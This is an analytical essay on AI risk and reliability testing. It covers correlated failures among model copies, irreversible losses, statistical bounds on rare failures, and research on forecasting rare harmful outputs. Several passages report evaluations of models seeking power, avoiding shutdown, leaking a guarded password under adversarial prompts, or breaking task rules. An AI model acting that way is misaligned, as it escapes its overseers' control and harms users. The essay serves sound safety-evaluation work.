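Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of doing worse than the safe rule from 1 in 2,300 to about one in six. Over a million rescues with the same correlation, the chance is still about 16 percent, because repetition averages out individual luck but not the shared condition. At a correlation of 1, all the rescues succeed or fail together, so the designer faces the user's original gamble with a hundred times as many lives at stake.

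The risky rule saves 150 people on average in every row, so a designer who cares only about the expected number saved should still choose it. But Thoma's argument was meant to persuade cautious people too, by showing that the risky rule would almost certainly do better, and that is no longer almost certain when outcomes are correlated.

For copies of one model, the shared condition may be a blind spot. Suppose the rescue centre's model has never learned that a certain type of mountain road floods after heavy rain. Every copy will overestimate the chance of reaching Accident 2 on such a road. Random sampling may make two copies respond differently to the same report, but it doesn't give either the missing knowledge. Copies may also depend on the same faulty weather service, and a developer can introduce a new error into all of them with one update. Their actions can also affect one another.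 Clatterbuck and colleagues mention the sudden crashes in markets dominated by fast automated traders.

The law of large numbers makes the result of a long series predictable whether the policy is good or bad, so a shared mistake about the odds can turn repetition from a protection into a danger. If the true chance of success at Accident 2 is 30 percent, but every copy believes it is 50 percent, the risky rule saves only 90 people per 100 cases on average. It then does worse than the safe rule in about 78 percent of series of 100 cases, and in about 99 percent of series of 1,000.

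Even an unlikely flaw can produce this much correlation. Suppose a flaw has a 10 percent chance of making every attempt at Accident 2 fail, and without the flaw each attempt has a five in nine chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 50 percent, and the correlation is about 0.11. But the risky rule has a 10 percent chance of saving nobody in 100 cases. Saving nobody would be practically impossible if the outcomes were independent. Two policies with the same average and almost the same correlation can therefore have very different worst cases.

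### Losses that end the series

In the cases so far, the centre could attempt another rescue after one failed, but some failures prevent any further decisions. If each decision carries the same risk p of such a failure, the chance of getting through n decisions is only (1 − p)^n, by the survival formula given earlier.

An irreversible loss limits how much a policy can gain on average. Suppose a risky policy earns 1 unit from each decision it survives but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each time of ending the series. It will earn 999 units on average, even if the number of possible decisions is unlimited. A safe policy that earns only half a unit per decision will keep gaining for as long as the decisions continue.

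| Possible decisions | Expected total, risky policy | Total, safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | about 632 | 500 |
| 10,000 | about 999 | 5,000 |

The safe policy overtakes the risky one after about 1,600 decisions. The risk is therefore worth taking once but not many times, which is the reverse of the pattern in Samuelson's story. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the table compares expected totals. Christiano's bound on the total shortfall doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the system goes on making decisions after its mistakes.

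The danger is smaller if the risk falls over time. A system whose annual risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year has a total risk of less than 2 percent, however long it operates. A developer who keeps finding and removing causes of fatal errors may therefore have a good reason to continue. But the annual risk still rises if the risk per decision halves while the system makes ten times as many decisions.

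An irreversible loss can also end the series for one party but not for another. If an agent destroys a small company's only records, that company may close while the developer's other customers carry on. With a million customers and an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 for each, about 1,000 companies a year would suffer such a loss. The developer could predict that number quite accurately if the failures were independent, and might still make a profit. Repetition makes the risk manageable for the developer without reducing it for any customer. Insurance could spread the financial loss, as it did for Samuelson's shipowners, but it couldn't restore the records.

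### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists too often average over imaginary parallel lives, when a real person lives through only one sequence of events. His best-known example is a coin toss that increases a player's wealth by 50 percent on heads and reduces it by 40 percent on tails. The expected gain is 5 percent per toss, but one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5.1 percent per toss.

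Suppose a player starts with $100 and stakes everything on each of 100 tosses. The average final wealth over all possible sequences is about $13,150, but the median player ends up with 52 cents, and only about 14 percent of players finish with more than $100. A few enormous fortunes account for almost all of the average. Peters calls a process "ergodic" if its average over time equals its average across parallel cases. This game is not ergodic, and he proposes that people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time instead of its expected value.

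Many economists think this misrepresents their theory. In a 2020 reply in Nature Physics, Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang argued that expected utility theory doesn't depend on ergodicity. The theory also doesn't tell people to maximise expected money. Somebody whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, would refuse to stake everything on Peters's coin even once. Long before Peters, Samuelson objected to treating the growth rate as everybody's goal. A strategy that almost certainly leaves people richer in the end may still be wrong for somebody who cares a great deal about the unlikely cases where it doesn't.

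The economists are right that their theory can handle Peters's coin toss, but his arithmetic is still a useful warning about how to report an AI system's results. A developer could truthfully say that users gain 5 percent on average even if the product ruins most of them.

The same coin can be worth playing under different terms. A player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth on each toss will typically gain about 0.6 percent per toss. Three players who each stake everything, but share the results equally after every toss, will typically gain about 1.6 percent if they toss separate coins. If they all bet on the same toss, sharing makes no difference and they still typically lose 5.1 percent. Developers can likewise limit how much any one decision can destroy and avoid relying on copies of the same model to make up for one another's losses.

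### The value of keeping options open

The archive example showed that waiting can be the better choice even if nobody is risk averse and no loss is fatal. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the same point in 1974 about developing natural land. Once people dam a valley, for instance, they can no longer preserve it if they learn that it is worth more than they thought.

An AI system that makes the same kind of decision many times can gain even more from waiting, because what its developer learns from one case may improve all the later ones. Suppose an agent is about to delete 100,000 apparently unused files belonging to different customers. If it first moves 1,000 of them to temporary storage and waits a month, the developer can see how often customers ask for them back and apply that lesson to the other 99,000. The developer pays for temporary storage for only 1,000 files.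 If the agent deleted all the files at once, the developer would discover any mistake too late to correct it.

Waiting has this value only if useful information will arrive in the meantime. If the agent can learn only by acting, a small trial whose effects people can reverse is better than waiting. Waiting can also remove options, as it would if the rescue centre held back its team until it knew the exact chance of success at Accident 2.

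### What would settle the question for a deployment

Whether repetition justifies a risk in a particular deployment depends largely on facts the developer can investigate, starting with whether the people or organisations that bear the losses also receive the gains. A shop that loses 20 euros on a bad refund can recover the money from thousands of good ones. A patient who receives the wrong treatment can't benefit from another patient's recovery, so the policy needs some justification beyond a good total, such as evidence that it lowers the risk for every group of patients.

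The developer can also test whether failures are independent. If decisions succeed half the time and are independent, the number of successes in batches of 100 should have a standard deviation of 5. If outcomes within each batch have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation should be about 16.5. Each batch should group decisions that might share a cause, such as those from the same week or with the same type of request, because random batches would hide the correlation.

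This test can't detect a flaw that affects every batch equally. All the decisions of one model version come from the same weights, so for this purpose a million of them count as one observation. Comparing several separately trained models on the same cases gives better evidence, though models trained on similar data may share a flaw. Until that evidence exists, a cautious developer should compare the worst plausible run of correlated losses with what the people affected could survive, and not rely on a figure like 0.04 percent, which assumes independence.

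A loss that would end the series should be judged by its total risk over the whole deployment. If an agent will make 10,000 irreversible changes to a company's only database, keeping the chance of destroying it below 1 percent requires a risk of at most about one in a million per change. A reliable backup could make most of those changes reversible, and the ordinary argument from repetition would apply to them. Without a backup, the company needs good evidence that the risk is that low, and a record of several thousand successful changes is far too short to provide it.

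## Whether testing can show that a rare failure is rare enough

A developer can calculate how many successful database changes it would take to show that the risk per change is below one in a million. For the rarest failures, the number needed is far larger than any practical test could include. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate such risks from fewer trials, either by measuring how close a system comes to failing or by searching for inputs that make it fail.

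### The rule of three

Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without a failure. For an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, we use the survival formula given earlier to find the failure rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent.

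A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bound the rate at one in a thousand, and about 3 million to bound it at one in a million. For a company with 5,000 successful database changes, the bound is 6 in 10,000. At that rate, the company would have about a 99.8 percent chance of destroying the database at least once in the next 10,000 changes, so its record doesn't rule out an almost certain loss.

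Good systems can fail this test too. A system that fails once in 2 million trials has half the failure rate that a limit of one in a million allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance, it would have to fail less than about once in 13 million trials. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in all to support the same bound.

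Three million trials may be affordable when each is a short reply that a program can check. At one cent each, they cost 30,000 dollars. If each trial is a long agent task that costs 5 dollars, the total is 15 million dollars. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Copies of one model that share a blind spot may all pass because no test case exposes it.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

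Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles on American roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support different claims about their safety, and how long that would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

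| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures during the test) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

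The first row uses the rule of three. The last row is calculated for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the cars caused only 5 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, showing that difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't show, before release, that developers' cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles now nearly match the 275 million in the table, but the 275 million applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo collected its miles by running a taxi service, so it got most of the evidence after deciding to release the cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the company's record provides convincing evidence about injuries but still little about deaths. Testing is likely to provide similarly little evidence about an AI agent's rare, irreversible errors.

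### The 1993 arguments about software

Aviation engineers had met the problem earlier, because their limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives the example of a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The program would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

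Testers can extrapolate from the bugs they have already removed to estimate how many they must remove in total, but the last ones may take too long to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after testers had removed one bug and on less than 0.1 percent after they had removed six. The failure rates fall roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that the program would be reliable enough after testers had removed 23 bugs. But the twenty-third bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

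Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But separately written versions may not fail independently. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

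A longer test might not reveal that software versions tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, so two independent ones would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose the true figure is once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely produce no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent even though the system would fail a thousand times as often as they thought. A feasible experiment can disprove a model of rare failures but can't confirm it for rates too low to observe.

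Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act slowly in use but run quickly in a test. If a system makes one decision a day and testers can run ten per second, they would expect to see one failure in about 1.3 years of testing at the same level of risk. Many AI agents are closer to this case than to a flight computer, since they seldom take irreversible actions and developers can run many copies at once. But someone has to judge whether each result was correct, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than producing it.

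Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the chance that a program that has not yet failed will keep running. For an observer who starts with no information about the program, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. By the same formula, after 10,000 decisions without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 526 without one is about 95 percent.

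Other evidence can raise the starting confidence, though usually not by much. Suppose a developer's last ten models all met a safety limit. If the observer again starts from ignorance, and the new model is similar to the old ones, the chance that it will also meet the limit is 11/12. Repairs create a further difficulty because any repair may introduce a new fault, and later repairs bring smaller gains, since the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time again. Retraining a language model can change its behaviour on many inputs at once, which makes the old test record even less informative.

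A December 2025 reply to Kalra and Paddock on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that they treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Developers always take precautions, so its author prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had. This is a fairer question, but as the author concedes, strong claims remain hard to prove because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

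### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far count each trial as a success or a failure, so a model that almost gave a harmful answer counts the same as one that came nowhere near doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), whose authors are mostly at Anthropic, uses near misses to forecast failures that haven't happened yet.

Their method starts from the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that the model will produce a given behaviour when run on that query. If the model refuses a query 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability for compliance is 0.1 percent. If the behaviour is one particular piece of text, testers can calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Otherwise, they have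 to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour.

Next, they convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million to −1.5 for 1 percent and 0.4 for 50 percent. The double logarithm spreads out very small probabilities, which would otherwise all look like zero. It also ensures that a forecast converted back from a score to a probability lies between 0 and 1.

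They then rank the test queries by score. Among 1,000 queries, about one in 1,000 scores as high as the top one and about one in 100 scores as high as the tenth. Let S be the fraction of queries that exceed a given score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at the high end:

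log S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the tenth-highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is −2.0, the highest is −1.5, and the other eight of the top ten lie on the line between them. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score expected by 0.5.

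| Number of queries | Highest expected score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 (the test) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

If the tester had run each of the 1,000 queries once, they would most likely have seen no failures, and the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the average failure rate. Even if the average is below that bound, some queries in a large deployment may cause a failure more than a third of the time.

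The same line also gives a forecast of aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. This risk can be high even if every query is fairly safe. If each of half a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the aggregate risk is about 39 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous instructions that a model ought to refuse. For each of 19 topics, they had a language model write 100,000 requests. They used small random samples to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the true values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

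Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where being off by a large factor may matter little in practice. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

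Underestimates matter most for safety, because they encourage a developer to release a dangerous model. The method leaned towards caution, since an unbiased one would underestimate risk half the time, but it still underestimated the worst query's risk in 34 percent of forecasts. The bell curve did so in 72 percent.

In most of these experiments, a failure meant producing one exact harmful sentence, although a model can convey the same information in many other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword, using 100 to 500 sampled answers per query. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. Sampling on this scale can miss rare failures, since 100 answers without a failure show only that the elicitation probability is probably below 3 percent.

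Another experiment was closer to an agent's decisions. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power or to avoid a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers need forecasts for the cases where no tested instruction made the bad choice the likelier one, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

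They also assume that the test queries come from the same source as the later ones, and they never forecast for a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test. A popular model answers billions of queries, so a forecast from a few thousand would have to cover a deployment about a million times the size of the test. They expect the line to extend that far, but Butler and Finelli's warning applies here, because a line that fits well over the range people can check may bend beyond it.

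### When the test set lacks a rare kind of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how such a forecast can fail even when the test and deployment queries come from the same source. The forecast is reliable only if the logarithm of S stays close to a straight line up to the size of the deployment and the test set contains the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores. A small random sample may easily miss a rare kind.

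In the example above, suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that makes the model fail 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the tester fits the line to ordinary queries and forecasts that the worst of 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of 19 percent. But about ten of the 100,000 will have a probability of 90 percent, causing about nine failures in total.

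Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error by source. Some of it is noise, because the top scores vary from one sample to the next. With ten scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found. If the true trend is a curve rather than a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the sample is missing a kind of query, the forecast will be too low, and a better method of fitting the line won't help if the ordinary queries carry no information about the rare ones.

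They found the same direction of error on real prompts. They took toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used a test of 250 prompts to forecast for a deployment of 2,050, only eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

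These results don't contradict those of Jones and colleagues, who had a model write their queries to specification. Queries from a single generator probably vary less than queries from real users, who may write things that no generator would produce. That makes the toxic prompts the more relevant test for a public release, although the first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm.

### Training a model to fail predictably

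Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of training queries at random into a small part, which stands in for the test, and a large part, which stands in for deployment. They use the small part to forecast the highest scores in the large part, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for example if its ordinary scores rise to meet its worst ones. This happened in an early experiment on training a model to keep a password secret. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent. The training method now uses each score only when doing so would push that score down, and adds a penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour.

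With these safeguards, the squared error in the password experiment fell by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model hadn't seen in training. Adversarial prompts made up only 0.32 percent of the queries, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training the model only to leak less, correcting the forecasts afterwards, or doing both reduced the error by a factor of less than 6. The safeguards also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as training the model only to leak less did.

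In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15 percent of the layouts were full of them. The new method reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, while training the agent to do better at its task reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method had an advantage only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for task training. These figures all refer to squared errors, so the typical error fell by less. A factor of 60 corresponds to an error about 8 times smaller, and a factor of 14 to one about 4 times smaller.

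Results on the real toxic prompts were more modest. The researchers' first attempts ruined the model's replies. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible then reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

The method also makes its own measure less reliable, because a model that learns to score well on the first word of its reply might still leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. This is reassuring about the kinds of attack they used. But the training can correct only the rare kinds of query that appear in the training data, so it doesn't protect against kinds the developer never thought of.

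### Seeking out the failures

In importance sampling, testers deliberately look for inputs that cause failures and then correct the estimated failure rate for having done so. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one in a million real prompts, and the model fails on a fifth of the prompts that contain it and on no others. The true failure rate is one in 5 million, so a tester who drew prompts at random would need about 5 million to find one failure. If the tester instead writes 1,000 prompts and puts the phrase in half of them, about 100 will cause a failure. The phrase is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so the tester divides the 100 failures by 500,000. Dividing the result by the 1,000 prompts gives an estimate of one in 5 million, which matches the true rate.

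In general, the tester multiplies the result for each input by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried this on three very small language models. They estimated how often a random input would make a model choose a particular word or word fragment as its next output. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish these probabilities, and selected outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

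Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both did better than random testing. Unlike the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, these methods estimate how often a failure will occur across all inputs, and importance sampling can account for a rare kind of query that random testing would miss.

It can do so only if a search finds that kind of query. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that scrambles its input like a cryptographic code. Nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, although it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur. The tester must also know how likely each input is in real use. Wu and Hilton knew the probabilities because they generated the inputs themselves, drawing each word independently. No developer has such probabilities for what millions of customers will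 type or for the situations an agent will meet.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no failures and so gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a correction based on the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's own method did better overall when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. A developer deciding whether to let an agent take irreversible actions has reason to prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

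Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection, that deliberately causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. The danger is slight for a text answer on a closed server but greater for an agent with access to real accounts or equipment. To test such an agent safely, testers would have to build a convincing copy of its surroundings.

### What would justify relying on a forecast

The most useful evidence would come from developers publishing forecasts before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. Existing studies check forecasts against sets of at most about 100,000 distinct queries. A record of real releases would show whether forecasts stay accurate when the number of queries grows a millionfold and when people adapt their queries to the model. This record would be reliable only if developers found the failures, since a monitor that misses half of them would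 halve the measured failure rate.

The rule of three also applies to the forecasts. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one forecast in 20 is too low by a factor of more than ten, developers would need 59 forecasts in a row without such an error. With one forecast per monthly release, this would take about five years. Forecasting several behaviours for each model would produce 59 forecasts sooner, but if the test set lacked one kind of query, all the forecasts for a model could be wrong together.

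Developers could begin with an easier check: remove one known kind of dangerous query from a test set, make a forecast from the rest, and see whether the forecast still covers the kind they removed. Schwarzer and Niekum did something similar when they drew their test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and forecast the results for the others. The squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training under the same split reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but the training included samples of the harsher attacks. A stricter experiment would withhold those samples from the training as well.

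For agents, researchers would also have to forecast whole sequences of actions. They can compute the probability of a single word in one calculation, but they need many complete runs to estimate the probability that an agent will delete the wrong archive after two hours of work. These studies have not shown that the highest scores for such tasks fall on a straight line.

The further a forecast is from the acceptable limit, the less accurate it needs to be. Suppose a company will accept a risk of one in a million. If past forecasts have been too low by a factor of up to 1,000, a forecast of one in 10 million doesn't justify a release, but one of less than one in a billion might. A forecast above the limit is a good reason to wait even now, because the most worrying error, leaving a kind of query out of the tests, makes forecasts too low.

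Where such evidence is lacking, a developer can follow Littlewood and Strigini's advice and avoid having to rely on an extremely low failure rate. They cite guidelines for British nuclear plants that never let engineers assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support that figure. The rest of the protection has to come from separate safeguards, such as a backup that the agent can't reach, and the developer needs good reason to think they won't fail from the same cause as the model.

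## Whether ordinary performance predicts conduct in exceptional decisions

Developers have far more evidence about an AI system's routine decisions than about its rare, irreversible ones. If models that do routine work well also behave well when a mistake would be final, developers can judge them by repeated performance and miss little. Otherwise, a model could rank first in every test of routine work and still be the wrong one to trust with a company's only database.

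### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

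Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. With only five runs, the score tends to be too high, because an agent that succeeds half the time at random will average 0.2 instead of 0. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs.

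Other results suggest that general progress carries over to safety. The newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones, and the most capable model from each company complied best. Most violations were mild or moderate, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Calibration also improved, meaning that recent models' reported confidence is closer to their actual accuracy.

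Even a well-calibrated agent's confidence may not show which decisions to check. An agent that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on the tasks it fails as on those it completes. Models' ability to distinguish likely failures from likely successes improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than their predecessors.

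The fall in violations is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the most severe ones. Five runs of each of 26 tasks make 130 runs per model. By the rule of three, a model with no severe violations in 130 independent runs could still commit one in about 2.3 percent of future runs, and the uncertainty is greater here because runs of the same task aren't independent.

### Succeeding every time

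Repeated runs are used to estimate pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. The more familiar pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. It is useful when a programmer can ask for several drafts and keep the one that works, but not when a single attempt can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs the task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

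pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and only one leaves out both failures. The estimate of pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Raising the success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 16.8 percent.

The two differ because 0.8 is an estimate from ten runs. Suppose the true success rate is 80 percent, so that pass^8 is 16.8 percent. A test of ten runs will then produce ten successes 11 percent of the time, nine successes 27 percent of the time and eight successes 30 percent of the time. For these results the formula gives estimates of 100, 20 and 2.2 percent, and it gives zero for anything lower. Over many tests the estimates average the correct 16.8 percent. Raising each observed rate to the eighth power gives an average of about 29 percent, because a lucky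 test raises the result by more than an unlucky one lowers it. The standard estimate is therefore very noisy for a single task, but its errors cancel out over a large set of tasks, unlike those of the simpler method.

It is a mistake to calculate a model's pass^8, the chance that it solves a task on all eight tries, by raising its average accuracy to the eighth power. A model that always solves 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 has a pass^8 of 80 percent. A model that solves each of the 100 tasks 80 percent of the time has the same accuracy on a single try, but its pass^8 is 16.8 percent.

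*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when all 16 answers had to be right.

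| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get 16 answers right in a row only about 70 percent of the time. It does much better because it fails nearly all its attempts at a few questions and almost none at the others. Its remaining errors are mostly consistent blind spots, which another attempt won't correct. Models from different companies share some blind spots. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three.

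Success on similar questions was weak evidence that a model would answer the next one correctly. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the four-question families with any failure, all the failures were on one question, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. A developer who sees an agent handle three kinds of refund request correctly may therefore have learned less than it seems about how it will handle a fourth.

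The same data also support the use of averages. Ranking the 18 models by accuracy on one try gives almost the same order as ranking them by 16 correct answers in a row, with only two neighbouring pairs reversed. The absolute scores also reflect a harsh test. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and human testers answered the original question in each family correctly 91 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. But answering easy questions consistently is still ordinary performance, so the similar rankings don't show which model would act best in an emergency.

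### Shorter tasks for higher reliability

The more reliable an agent has to be, the shorter the tasks it can take on. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, and completes tasks of length T half the time. It then completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), so the length it can complete with probability q is:

t = T × ln q ÷ ln 0.5

For 99 percent reliability this is about 0.0145T, or 1/69 of the length it completes half the time.

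We can check the formula against measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a human expert, and a model's 50 percent horizon as the length at which the model should succeed half the time. The LessWrong user tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

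| Required reliability | Share of the 50% length | Formula's prediction for GPT-5 | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 2 minutes | none |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 12 seconds | none |

The formula was too optimistic at 80 percent, and it was less accurate for a later model. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent. The ratio between them is about 14, whereas a constant failure rate would give about 3. METR corrected an error in its calculations in early March. Two days later, Cotra put the 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

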